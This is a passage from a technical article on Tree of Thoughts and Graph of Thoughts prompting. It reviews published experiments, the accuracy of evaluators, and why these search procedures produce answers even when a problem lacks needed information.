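Two routes have reached the same pair, 4 and 6. A tree treats them as separate states, whereas a graph could merge them. The third equation is 4 × 6 = 24, and in a final call the model writes out the whole solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. The wrong label at the first level did no harm because the search had also kept better states. But the search keeps three states at every level whatever their labels, so it also keeps one of the two "impossible" states at the second level.

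The experiment used three levels and kept five states at each. The evaluator scored every candidate three times, and its middle label was "maybe" instead of "likely". Six pairs of numbers and four operations give 24 possible first steps, followed by 12 second steps and 4 third steps, so the full tree has only 1,152 paths. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives the same size for Countdown, a similar puzzle, with four numbers. A short program could try every path almost instantly, so the game is useful only as a test of whether a language model can guide a search.

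### The 2023 experiments with GPT-4

Yao and colleagues ran their tests in May 2023. On 100 of the harder games, the results were as follows:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.3% | – |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | – |
| Most common answer of 100 chains | 9.0% | – |
| Best of 100 plain answers | 33% | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree, keeping one state | 45% | – |
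| Tree, keeping five states | 74% | $0.74 |

The two "best of 100" rows count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts was right, which assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the right one. The tree search had no such checker and still solved about 50% more puzzles than the best of 100 chains. It also generated slightly less text, about 5,500 tokens per puzzle against 6,700, but cost more in dollars.

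In the writing task, GPT-4 was given four random sentences and had to write a passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. The tree was very shallow. GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from it and voted again. GPT-4 also graded the results for coherence out of 10, and the average was 6.19 for a plain prompt, 6.93 for a chain of thought and 7.56 for the tree. Some of Yao's team compared passages without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred the tree's passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain's in 21. The tree cost about five times as much, and the simpler method of having GPT-4 revise its plain answer up to five times did about as well, raising the score to 7.67.

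For its third task, 20 crosswords on 5×5 grids, Tree of Thoughts used a depth-first search of up to 100 steps. After each new word, the evaluator assessed whether every remaining clue could still be answered, and the search backtracked if any could not. The tree got 60% of words right and completed four of the 20 puzzles, while a chain of thought got 15.6% of words right. Without backtracking, the tree's word accuracy fell to 20%.

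Switching off pruning lowered it to 41.5%, but pruning also caused mistakes in the crosswords. GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct entry impossible only because it did not know a word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". The search without pruning found the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the pruned search could not solve within its 100 steps.

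Tree of Thoughts gained little on ordinary benchmarks. In samples of 100 questions, it raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. Yao and colleagues attribute the StrategyQA result to a lack of outside knowledge.

### How good the evaluator has to be

A search is only useful if the right branches tend to score higher. Suppose it keeps one state per level, and there is always at least one good candidate. If the evaluator picks a good one with probability p at each of three levels, the search succeeds with probability p³, which is 73% for p = 0.9 but only 34% for p = 0.7. Keeping more states per level makes scoring errors less harmful, because a good state then only has to rank among the best few.

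In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate the evaluator must be for tree search to beat re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete answers and the evaluator picks one. Their tasks were school mathematics and turning questions into database queries, and the model answered both by writing short programs. To control the evaluator's accuracy, they gave it the true score and inverted that score a fixed share of the time. Tree search did worse than re-ranking at 80% accuracy or less and began to do better at about 90%.

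Most real evaluators of the time fell short of that. Given a correct and an incorrect database query from Spider, one of the test sets, GPT-3.5 scored the correct one higher 67% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 76.5% of the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 90% when it could see the results of running each query. Even then, tree search answered 66% of the questions correctly and re-ranking 67%. On a harder set of queries, tree search took about 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 for re-ranking.

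Scoring errors do more damage during a search than in re-ranking, where the complete answers exist before the evaluator scores any of them. If a wrong partial program gets a high score during a search, the search explores little else, so a correct program may never appear.

GPT-4 makes mistakes when checking answers to the Game of 24, even though a finished expression either equals 24 or does not. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 rejected 20.7% of correct expressions and accepted 10.4% of wrong ones. Having GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers lowered its success rate from 5% to 3%. With an exact program as the checker, repeating the original prompt up to 25 times solved 42% of the puzzles. Most of the benefit in these experiments came from many guesses and a reliable checker, and the content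 of the criticism made little difference.

There is also evidence that the evaluator matters less than the model that writes the candidates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, varied the two separately, using Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. These are the percentages of Game of 24 puzzles solved:

| Model writing the thoughts | Chain of thought | Tree, 2B evaluator | Tree, 8B evaluator | Tree, 70B evaluator |
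|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4 | 10.8 | 33.4 | 33.8 |

When the small model wrote the thoughts, the search did poorly with every evaluator. Replacing the 8B evaluator with the 70B one made almost no difference. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that a large model should write the thoughts and a small one can judge them. Yao and colleagues had found something similar. With GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 scoring, the search solved 64% of puzzles, compared with 31% when the roles were reversed.

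But the bottom row also shows that the evaluator has to be good enough. With the 2B evaluator, the tree was no better than a chain, and with the 8B one it solved three times as many puzzles. The two papers are compatible if how good the evaluator must be depends on the task. Judging whether two or three small numbers can make 24 is probably within reach of a fairly small model, while judging a half-written database query is much harder. The wording of the evaluator's prompt matters too. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) reports much better results with GPT-3.5 after a change to that prompt.

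### Later comparisons with sampling and reasoning models

In principle, repeated sampling could find anything that a tree search finds, because every path through the tree is a chain the model might have written by itself, given enough attempts. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) makes this point and describes the advantage of a tree as efficiency. It puts the efficiency gain in the Game of 24 at nearly a factor of four.

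That saving does not hold for every task. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested search on 23 mathematical problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a process reward model, a model trained to score individual steps. Tree search used more computation than sampling several complete solutions and choosing the highest-scoring one, and it did no better. The scores became less reliable as the reasoning got longer, so they guided the search poorly on problems that needed long reasoning, where planning ahead should have helped.

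Reasoning models offer a different alternative, since they can try several approaches within one long chain. Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, compared the methods on eleven tasks. Their trees used a breadth-first search that kept five states, or ten for planning. The table gives the percentages correct on four of the tasks:

| Task | GPT-4o, chain of thought | GPT-4o, tree | o1, plain prompt |
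|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 14.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Packing items into bins | 75.0 | 77.0 | 99.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 47.0 | 41.4 | 90.0 |
| Logical deduction | 91.8 | 32.8 | 74.0 |

Tree of Thoughts greatly improved GPT-4o's results in the Game of 24, barely improved them in packing, and worsened them on the other two tasks. The reasoning model o1 beat the tree on all four without any external search. The comparison was not at equal cost, since o1 was expensive to run, but the tree was expensive too, at around $60 for 100 Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4o. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the tree used 18 times as many tokens as a vote among five chains and scored 60.0%, compared with 86.7% for the vote.

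Deeper trees did not help with longer problems. In trip planning and block stacking, the tree's advantage for Llama 3.1 405B faded beyond about four levels, and the tree eventually did worse than a single chain. Parashar and colleagues suggest that the model's biases at each step add up along the path.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics with a known result or code with tests. On such tasks, methods that estimate the value of a state from many trial runs commonly report gains of 10–40% over a single answer. On open-ended tasks the gains are usually marginal, and with a poor evaluator, more searching can lower accuracy. According to the survey, published gains are also hard to compare because papers differ in how they count the computation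 used by the evaluator and for checking.

### What the search returns when every branch fails

None of the experiments above included a puzzle without a solution, but the algorithm is explicit enough to show what would happen. Its last line is:

return G(p_θ, argmax_{s ∈ S_T} V_T(s), 1)

Here V_T(s) is the score of state s at the last level, and G is the call that has the model p_θ write one continuation. The line picks the state with the highest score and has the model write an answer from it. At least one state always has the highest score, however low that score is, so the search still produces an answer when the evaluator has labelled every state "impossible".

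The numbers 1, 1, 1 and 1 can't make anything larger than 4, so a good evaluator would label every state "impossible" at all three levels. The search would still keep up to five states at each level and finish by prompting the model for an equation. The model might reply that there is no solution, but no step of the algorithm calls for that reply. The labels affect only the ranking, and the user never sees them.

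Depth-first search instead compares scores with a fixed threshold. If every first step scores below the threshold, the search ends without recording an answer. In the crossword experiment, however, Yao and colleagues had the program print the deepest grid it had reached, so it always returned a grid, even an incomplete one.

Long's algorithm does have a separate output for failure. It returns "nil" (an empty result) if it finds no valid solution within a set number of rounds. But this means only that the search ran out of rounds. That happened on one 4×4 puzzle and two 5×5 puzzles, after 100 rounds each, and Long attributed the 4×4 failure to the simple controller, not the puzzle.

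So neither version has an output that means "this cannot be settled". A rule that reported failure when every label was "impossible" would be easy to add to the breadth-first search, but the report would be only as reliable as the evaluator and the candidates. The model might not have proposed the right first step, or might have rejected it, as GPT-4 did with "agend".

Even a perfect version of that rule would not detect missing information. The puzzle with four 1s is complete, and trying every combination proves that it has no solution. Suppose instead that the prompt gives 4, 9 and 10 and mentions a fourth number without saying what it is. If the number is 1, then 4 + 9 + 10 + 1 = 24. If it is 13, the solution is the one worked out above. A model that assumes the number is 1 reaches 24, and an evaluator that checks only the arithmetic would label that branch "sure", so a rule that waits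 for every branch to fail would never apply. To catch the error, the evaluator would have to check where the 1 came from, but under the value prompt for the Game of 24 it judges only whether the remaining numbers can reach 24.

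## Graph of Thoughts: what merging partial solutions adds

A tree search can choose between two branches but cannot combine them. If one plan for an essay has a good opening and another has a good ending, the search has to give up one of them. Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *Graph of Thoughts*. They compare merging to a person dropping one line of reasoning, starting another, and then noticing that an idea from the first would fit into the second.

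The Graph of Thoughts experiments use merging for a more routine purpose, combining the results after the model splits a large problem into parts and solves each one separately.

### Three ways to change the graph

The framework has four components, (G, 𝒯, ℰ, ℛ):

- G = (V, E) is the graph of thoughts so far. V is the set of thoughts, and an edge in E from t₁ to t₂ means that the prompt for t₂ explicitly included t₁.
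- 𝒯 is the set of transformations, the permitted ways of changing the graph.
- ℰ is the evaluator. It can look at the whole graph when it scores a thought, because some scores depend on how a thought compares with others.
- ℛ is a ranking function that returns the h best thoughts, usually those with the highest scores.

A transformation adds a set of thoughts V⁺ and a set of edges E⁺. It can also remove sets V⁻ and E⁻, for example to save space in the prompt:

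V′ = (V ∪ V⁺) \ V⁻ and E′ = (E ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻

The three main transformations remove nothing:

| Transformation | New thoughts, V⁺ | New edges, E⁺ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | {v₁⁺, …, vₖ⁺} | {(v, v₁⁺), …, (v, vₖ⁺)} | Write k sorted versions of a list |
| Refine | None | {(v, v)} | Correct a sorted list |
| Aggregate | {v⁺} | {(v₁, v⁺), …, (vₖ, v⁺)} | Merge k sorted lists into one |

Chains and trees can be built with the Generate operation alone. Refining adds a loop from a thought to itself, because the model rewrites that thought in place. Only aggregation gives a thought more than one parent.

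### A plan written in advance

Before the run starts, the user writes a Graph of Operations, which lists the operations, their order and their dependencies, so the model doesn't choose which transformation comes next. An ordinary program called the Controller then carries out this plan. At each step, other modules build the prompt from the relevant thoughts, extract the result from the model's output and score it. The Controller adds each new thought and its score to a record, but the plan doesn't change during the run.

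The main example is sorting a list of digits from 0 to 9 with repeats. The models of 2023 could sort short lists, but in longer ones they tended to lose or add copies of repeated digits. For the list 3, 1, 3, 0, 5, 1, 9, 5, a run might go like this (the attempts are invented):

1. The model splits the list into 3, 1, 3, 0 and 5, 1, 9, 5.
2. It sorts each part several times. Its attempts at the first part include 0, 1, 3 and 0, 1, 3, 3.
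3. A program scores the attempts by counting errors. The first of these has one error and the second has none.
4. The program keeps the best attempt at each part, 0, 1, 3, 3 and 1, 5, 5, 9.
5. The model gets both lists in one prompt and tries several times to merge them. The program scores these attempts too and keeps 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 9.

Longer lists need more rounds of merging. *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) describes a plan for 128 numbers that splits them into eight lists of 16, merges neighbouring lists in three rounds and finishes with attempts to repair the result.

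The score is the sum of two counts, X + Y. For an input a₁, …, aₙ and an output b₁, …, bₘ,

X = Σᵢ sgn(max(bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁, 0))

Y = Σ_d |(number of d's in the output) − (number of d's in the input)|

where i runs from 1 to m − 1 and d from 0 to 9. X counts the neighbouring pairs in the output that are in the wrong order. Y counts how far the output departs from the input in its number of 0s, 1s and so on.

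For the input 3, 1, 3, 0, the output 0, 1, 3 has a total error of 1. Every neighbouring pair is in order, so X = 0, but the input has two 3s and the output has only one, so Y = 1. The output 0, 3, 1, 3 also has an error of 1, because one neighbouring pair is out of order (X = 1) and every number appears as often as in the input (Y = 0). Replacing a 3 with a second 1, as in 0, 1, 1, 3, gives an error of 2, because the output has one 3 too few and one 1 too many.

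The score is only a rough measure of how well the model sorted the list. The output 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 has only one adjacent pair in descending order (9, 0), so its error is 1 even though every digit is in the wrong place. But a program can calculate the score exactly from the input and output lists, which avoids the mistakes GPT-4 made when judging crossword entries.

### Latency and volume

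Besta and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer a graph. They use two measures to compare methods that each generate about N thoughts. Latency is the number of steps from the first thought to the final one. The volume of a thought is the number of earlier thoughts that have a path to it and so could have influenced it. Low latency and high volume are both desirable.

The graph in this comparison is a tree in which each thought has k branches, followed by a mirror image of the tree that merges the branches until one thought is left. The last column of the table adds a small example for each method:

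| Method | Latency | Volume | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | N | N | 22 thoughts in a row: 21 steps, volume 21 |
| Self-consistency with k chains | N/k | N/k | Three chains of 7 after a shared start: 7 steps, volume 7 |
| Tree | logₖ N | O(logₖ N) | 15 thoughts, two branches each: 3 steps, volume 3 |
| Graph | logₖ N | N | The same tree and its mirror image, 22 thoughts: 6 steps, volume 21 |

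The formulas leave out constants, so they match the examples only roughly. A tree has a low volume because a thought at the end of a branch can draw only on the thoughts along that branch. A chain has a high volume, but the model must write its thoughts one after another. A graph has the high volume of a chain, but its latency is closer to a tree's because the model can work on the branches in parallel.

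A thought's volume is an upper limit on how many earlier thoughts influenced it. In the sorting example, the attempts the program discards never enter a later prompt, so the final list has a lower volume than the number of thoughts suggests. Volume also counts earlier thoughts whether or not they contain facts. If the graph with 22 thoughts worked on the dog's dose of prednisone, its last thought would have a volume of 21, but any figure for the dog's weight in those thoughts would be a guess, and merging could carry that guess from one branch into the final answer.

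### The experiments of 2023

Besta and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: sorting, finding the elements two sets share, counting the countries named in a text, and merging overlapping confidentiality agreements into one document. They used 100 inputs per task, or 50 for document merging. They relied mainly on GPT-3.5 for budget reasons. Llama-2 usually did worse and was too slow to yield enough samples.

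They compared the graph with a plain prompt, a chain of thought and two trees. One tree had many branches and few levels, and the other had fewer branches and more levels, which usually made it cheaper. The sorting results were as follows:

| Numbers to sort | Compared with | Median error of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Cheaper tree | Almost the same |
| 64 | Cheaper tree | About 61% lower |
| 64 | Chain of thought | About 65% lower |
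| 64 | Plain prompt | About 83% lower |
| 128 | Cheaper tree | About 69% lower |
| 128 | Wider tree | About 62% lower, at over 31% lower cost |

The advantage grew with the length of the list. This would be expected if splitting helps by reducing each part to a size the model can handle, since a list of 32 is already close to that size.

The graph cost far more than a chain or a plain prompt, largely because each generating step produced several thoughts. The paper omits its self-consistency results on the grounds that they added no relevant insight, so it does not show how well voting among many chains would have done for the same money.

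Besta and colleagues report that the graph also gave the best results on the other three tasks. In the counting task, the plan split the text into passages that could be as short as one sentence. Every prompt repeated the worked examples, so using more passages increased the total amount of prompt text. They limited this increase by shortening the examples.

Document merging was the only task in which the language model did the scoring. It rated each merged document from 0 to 10 for lack of repetition and for information retained, three times each. The document's score was the harmonic mean of the two average ratings. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than the ordinary average is, so a document with 9 for retention and 4 for lack of repetition scores about 5.5 instead of 6.5.

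In a review in *Position*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give less favourable figures for document merging. A chain of thought scored 6.52 with about 3,200 tokens, the graph 7.56 with 27,700 and the tree 7.72 with 51,500. The graph therefore scored slightly lower than the tree with little more than half the tokens, and about one point higher than the chain with nearly nine times the tokens.

Fricke and colleagues repeated the comparison on lists of 128 numbers, again with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The tree averaged 18.4 mistakes and cost 15.9 cents per list, while the graph averaged 12.7 mistakes and cost 5.0 cents. The graph made 31% fewer mistakes, about half the improvement that Besta and colleagues reported, although one figure compares averages and the other medians. It also cost 69% less, a larger saving than in the original. Automatic tuning of the settings changed the error counts only slightly,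 to 18.2 for the tree and 12.1 for the graph, so the graph's lead in this test probably did not come from a lucky choice of settings.

This comparison measures the combined effect of splitting and merging. In Fricke's version of the tree, the model writes several sorted versions of the whole 128-number list, the program keeps the best one, and the model then tries to correct it. In the graph, the model first sorts lists of 16, which is much easier. Merging makes the splitting useful, but the model can also lose a digit during the merge.

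### What the user has to supply

Sorting, counting and set intersection all divide into parts that the model can solve independently. Besta and colleagues recommend dividing a task until the model can usually solve each part with a single prompt. They found that combining the results was usually easier than solving the large problem directly. Many questions do not divide this way. Deciding whether a contract is fair, for example, may require reading a clause on page 2 together with another on page 30.

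Even when a task can be divided, someone has to know how to divide it. Suppose the user wants the elements common to {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The published plan splits only the second set, compares {3, 4} and {5, 6} with the whole first set, and combines the results to get {3, 4}. A plan that split both sets and compared only the first halves with each other and the second halves with each other would find nothing in common, so the model could carry out every step perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

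Fricke and colleagues compare 15 prompting methods in a table and list Graph of Thoughts as the only one whose structure a person has to write entirely by hand. Wang, Hu and colleagues also say it depends on careful manual design. In their later survey of prompting methods, Besta and colleagues list high cost and a restriction to simple tasks among the field's weaknesses.

The scoring also limits what these results show. For set intersection and counting, the error formula compares a thought with the correct result, so the scoring program must already have the answer. Sorting can be scored without the answer, but any programming language can sort 128 numbers instantly. These tasks are useful for measuring how well a language model performs under a given plan, but they provide less evidence about cases in which no program can check the parts.

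### Letting a model steer the graph

Later researchers tried to remove the need for a fixed plan. *ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model chooses the next operation and another carries it out. The first model receives a list of the available operations, the current graph as text and a record of its earlier choices. It writes an analysis of the situation before choosing. Because its choices vary from run to run, the system asks it five times and takes the most common choice.

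The system has five operations: decompose a problem, solve a part, refine a faulty solution, remove low-scoring thoughts, and aggregate partial solutions. It works in a loop until it finds a solution or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Gimenes and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters for both roles. They compared it with a direct prompt and with three fixed graphs, whose settings they had tuned with different amounts of automatic search. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with tests. The sorting rows give the average error, so lower is better there:

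| Task | Direct prompt | Fixed graphs | ARIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, % solved | 77.4 | 60.1–67.5 | 89.0 |
| Sorting 32 numbers | 0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.22 |
| Sorting 64 numbers | 5.07 | 2.22–3.46 | 9.15 |
| Sorting 128 numbers | 12.75 | 12.65–18.65 | 32.74 |

On the programming problems, the fixed graphs did worse than a single direct prompt, although they used between 8 and 35 calls to the model. ARIES did best, with about five calls, but it had access to test results, which a model answering a direct prompt lacks.

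In the 2023 sorting results with GPT-3.5, the graph's advantage over the other methods grew as the lists got longer. But with the much larger Llama model, the best fixed graph was hardly better than a direct prompt for sorting 128 numbers, and the other two were worse.

ARIES itself failed on the longer lists, mainly in merging, which accounted for 86% of the model's errors at 64 numbers and 68% at 128. In the fixed graphs for 32 numbers, an attempt to merge two sorted lists succeeded 60% of the time. Combining eight lists takes seven merges. If every merge had the same chance and the model tried each one once, all seven would succeed only about 3% of the time. With five tries at each merge and a program to pick out a correct one, the figure would be 93%. Both figures are probably too high, because real merges of longer lists are harder. A fixed plan can require repeated attempts at every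 merge, whereas in ARIES a model has to decide when to try again.

A smaller model was worse at guiding the reasoning. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama in both roles, ARIES had an average error of 1.29 on lists of 32 items, compared with 0.73 for the best fixed graph and 2.2 for a direct prompt.

*Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a different choice, namely which thoughts to break down further. The model writes up to three thoughts at a time and classifies each as complex or not. It answers a simple thought directly and opens a new, smaller graph for a complex one. The paper reports that this improved GPT-4o-mini's results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by up to 46.2% over direct answers.

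One of the paper's examples is a question about the distance to a quasar whose light peaks at 790 nanometres. The final thought draws on the whole graph and gives the correct answer of 8 gigaparsecs. It gives a "consensus" and the typical distances of similar quasars as its reason, and shows no calculation. A thought can therefore have a high volume and still offer little support for its conclusion. The complexity check determines only whether a thought needs further division, and the procedure produces an answer either way.

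In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) move all the planning from the language model to a small separate network, trained by reinforcement learning to build the plan one layer at a time. At each step, the network can add an operation, remove the last layer or stop. To keep training cheap, they measured how often GPT-3.5 succeeded on inputs of each size and trained the network on a simulation with those success rates. The system solved about 94% of problems of the sizes used in training, and about 75% when the test problems included larger ones.

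In this system, "stop" means submitting the result for checking against the correct answer. A correct result earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 20, with a small deduction for the depth of the graph. The scoring gives no reward for stopping on the grounds that a problem has no answer, so it does not train the network to do that.

Riesen and von Niederhäusern also checked whether newer models still have the weakness that splitting is supposed to fix. They asked two recent models to add up lists of up to 48 digits in a single step. Both stayed accurate on longer lists than the older models did, but their accuracy still fell as the lists grew. Splitting may therefore still help newer models on long enough inputs, but the researchers did not run these models with a graph in this test.

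### The operations in the published code

Besta's team released its program as SPCL's *graph of thoughts*, named after its laboratory at ETH Zurich. The sorting examples there, together with the code reproduced in a tutorial, Weights & Biases' *Chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought, and graph-of-thought*, use six operations:

| Operation | What it does in the sorting examples |
|---|---|
| Generate | Calls the model to write new thoughts, such as five sorted versions of one part |
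| Selector | Picks out the thoughts that belong to a particular part |
| Score | Runs the program that counts errors |
| KeepBestN | Keeps the N thoughts with the best scores, here one |
| Aggregate | Calls the model to merge the sorted parts, with ten attempts |
| GroundTruth | Tests the final result for correctness |

None of the six operations is for asking the user a question or declining to answer, and neither are the five in ARIES. KeepBestN, like the last line of the tree search, keeps the best attempt even if all of them are poor. But the program also saves the scores with the output, so a user who opens the file can see that a sorted list contains, say, four errors.

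That score depends on the list in the prompt, so if the user meant to enter eight numbers but typed seven, a sorted list of those seven has an error of 0.

Users can add their own operations, which could include one that asks a person a question. The framework by Fricke and colleagues accepts any operation a developer can write in Python, including one that looks up information. But in both cases, someone would have to write the operation and decide where in the plan it belongs.

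In the document-merging task, suppose every draft agreement leaves the length of the confidentiality period blank. A merged version that also leaves it blank can score 10 for both retaining information and avoiding repetition. A version in which the model has filled in "two years" can also score 10 on both, because neither rating measures whether the merged document contains anything that the drafts did not.

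## The view that none of the three can detect missing information

Some researchers think that reasoning methods fail to detect missing facts because of how the methods work, and that better prompts of the same kind would not help. Liu and colleagues, who make the strongest claim, argue that chains and trees reason forward from the given premises and implicitly assume that those premises are complete and consistent. If a premise is missing, the model tends to write a plausible but wrong solution or to invent content. Liu and colleagues call this weakness "inherent to the forward reasoning approach itself", because the approach does not check whether it has enough information to start with.

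In *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a narrower claim about choosing questions. When a patient reports only a headache, for example, a doctor has to decide what to ask next. They say that chain-of-thought prompting and Tree of Thoughts let a model reason over its own intermediate thoughts but "lack effective signals" for finding the questions that would reveal critical information. Their own method adds a signal by scoring each question on how much its answer should reduce uncertainty. A model could lack such signals even if it always noticed when information was missing.

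Gu and colleagues argue that structured reasoning methods in general have a "solve-only" bias, including prompts that break a question into smaller ones or separate planning from execution. They say these methods have no formal mechanism for checking that a problem is sound before solving it. None of these passages mentions Graph of Thoughts, but the reasoning applies equally to it.

### An argument in four steps

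None of these papers sets out the whole argument, but their remarks and the published procedures support one with four steps:

1. No step in a chain, tree or graph brings in facts from outside the prompt and the model.
2. The scores measure progress toward an answer, and ignore whether the given facts support one.
3. The procedures have no output that means "ask the user" or "leave this to someone else".
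4. The worked examples and test problems all have answers.

If all four are true, a missing fact doesn't stop the procedure, and nothing in the procedure tells the model to look for one.

The published designs largely support the claim about outside facts. Yao and colleagues note that their tree grows only from the model's own thoughts, unlike an earlier method that added retrieved paragraphs to its search tree. They suggest in a footnote that retrieval or web access could help when the model lacks knowledge, as it did with "agend". Graph of Thoughts allows a person to score the thoughts, which would let in outside information, but a program or the model did the scoring in all four of its experiments.

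Tree of Thoughts uses an evaluator to judge progress towards solving the problem. Graph of Thoughts defines every node as holding an initial, intermediate or final solution, and scores a thought to find out whether the current solution is "good enough". A node could contain the sentence "this cannot be solved", but that paper's scoring formulas would give it no credit.

The algorithms have no output for asking for information or deferring, and the required answer format can make this worse. When Yao and colleagues applied Tree of Thoughts to StrategyQA, the prompt required the model to end with either "the answer is yes" or "the answer is no".

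Allowing a model to abstain is not enough to make it detect missing information reliably. *TreeCut*, a 2025 test built from artificial word problems, asked models to reason step by step and to point out unanswerable questions. On some of the hardest problems, GPT-4o solved 84% of the answerable versions but recognised only 39% of the unanswerable ones.

*Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) found no unanswerable questions in the popular collections of word problems, including GSM8K and MultiArith, two of the main tests of chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers had to hire annotators to rewrite existing questions into 2,600 unanswerable ones.

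An obvious remedy is to add an unanswerable example to the prompt, and *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this on problems with no solution. Without help, no model scored above 15%. A warning in the prompt and a worked example of an unsolvable problem largely corrected GPT-4.5-Preview, but DeepSeek-R1 still did badly. A problem with no solution differs from one with a missing fact, so the result applies only roughly to missing information. It suggests that the choice of examples explains the failure for some models but not for others.

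### The apples problem in a chain, a tree and a graph

In the shortened apples problem, John bought some apples and gave 3 to Mary, and the question is how many he had originally. The outputs below are invented, but the procedures follow the published ones as far as possible.

A chain might begin, "To find the original number, add the 3 apples he gave away to the number he has left." The next sentence needs a number that the prompt does not contain. The model may write "The problem does not say how many are left", or it may write "He has 5 left, so he had 8." Solved examples that all end in a number presumably make the second continuation more likely. Another chain might skip this step and go straight from "He gave away 3" to "The answer is 3."

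Even if the model writes that the number is missing, it may still answer. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested reasoning models on problems with missing premises. In about 20% of the failures, the model had recognised in its reasoning that it needed to ask for information and then answered anyway.

Yao and colleagues published a version of Tree of Thoughts for school mathematics. The model writes five strategies and votes for the best, then writes five solutions based on it and votes again. Suppose four of the strategies are "add the apples given away to the apples left" in various wordings, and the fifth is "point out that the number left is missing". The prompt requires the answer to end with "the answer is n", where n is a number. The fifth strategy is the right one, but it cannot meet that requirement, which counts against it when the model votes for the most promising way to follow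 the instructions.

Branching makes it more likely that at least one strategy mentions the missing information. If each of five strategies independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it, at least one will do so 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). But if the vote picked one of the five at random, the chosen strategy would still mention it only 20% of the time, the same as a single chain. The extra branches improve detection only if the evaluator is more likely to choose strategies that point out missing facts, and its prompt contains no instruction to do so.

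Besta and colleagues did not publish a graph for word problems, so a user would have to design one. A natural design would extract the quantities from each sentence, merge them into an equation, solve it several times and keep the best attempt. "John bought some apples" gives an unknown x, and "He gave 3 to Mary" gives the number 3. The missing information should be easiest to see at the merging step, where the equation is x − r = 3 and neither sentence gives r, the number of apples John has left. But the next step is to solve whatever equation the model has written.

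The attempts might then be 8 − 5 = 3, 10 − 7 = 3 and 4 − 1 = 3. A program that checks the arithmetic would find no error in any of them, so keeping the best one would mean choosing arbitrarily among the answers 8, 10 and 4. Three different answers with perfect scores are good evidence that the problem is incomplete, but the plan has no step that uses the tie, and only one answer is kept.

### Why reasoning cannot supply the fact

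The claim that no step brings in outside facts can be made exact. Let X be the prompt, W the model's parameters (its weights) and Y the missing fact. Let R be the reasoning trace, taken here to include every branch and score as well as the text of a single chain. The model produces R from X, W and random numbers that have nothing to do with Y. Once X and W are fixed, the true value of Y therefore makes no difference to the probability of any trace:

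p(r | y, x, w) = p(r | x, w)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. In this case it is

I(Y; R | X, W) = E[ log₂ ( p(R | Y, X, W) / p(R | X, W) ) ] = 0

where E is the average over all the possible cases. The two probabilities in the fraction are equal, so the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Suppose John is equally likely to have any number of apples left from 0 to 7. With eight possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It is still 3 bits after one chain of thought, a hundred chains, or a graph that merges them all. If John replies "5", it falls to zero.

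The result also covers trees and graphs, because the program that runs them builds each new prompt from the original prompt and earlier thoughts. The result does not hold if the procedure includes a web search, a reply from the user or a score from someone who knows the answer. For example, if the scoring program had John's real number, it would score the branch that guessed 5 higher, and the trace would contain information about Y.

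Reasoning can improve a guess without contradicting the equation. If the owner in the prednisone example mentions her dog's breed, the model may use the breed's typical weight to work out a sensible range. Reasoning helps the model use knowledge already in its parameters, but the trace adds no evidence about this particular dog.

### Why reasoning might still reveal the gap

Detecting that a fact is missing is a different task from supplying it. On an ordinary reading of the words, whether a problem is underspecified depends only on the prompt. Let S be 1 if the prompt fixes a single answer and 0 if it does not. Then

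H(S | X) = 0

where H is the remaining uncertainty. The prompt already determines S, so no outside fact is needed to work it out, although the reasoning may be difficult.

A model can easily prove that the apple problem is underspecified by calculating that John had 8 apples if 5 are left and 9 if 6 are left.

Counting the unknowns is not enough. If the question were how many more apples John had before the gift than after it, the answer would be x − r = 3, even though x and r are both unknown. For linear equations that don't contradict each other, the exact rule is that the facts determine a quantity only if multiples of the given equations add up to an equation for it. The story gives x − r = 3, and no multiple of that equation leaves x on its own. Adding the fact r = 5 gives

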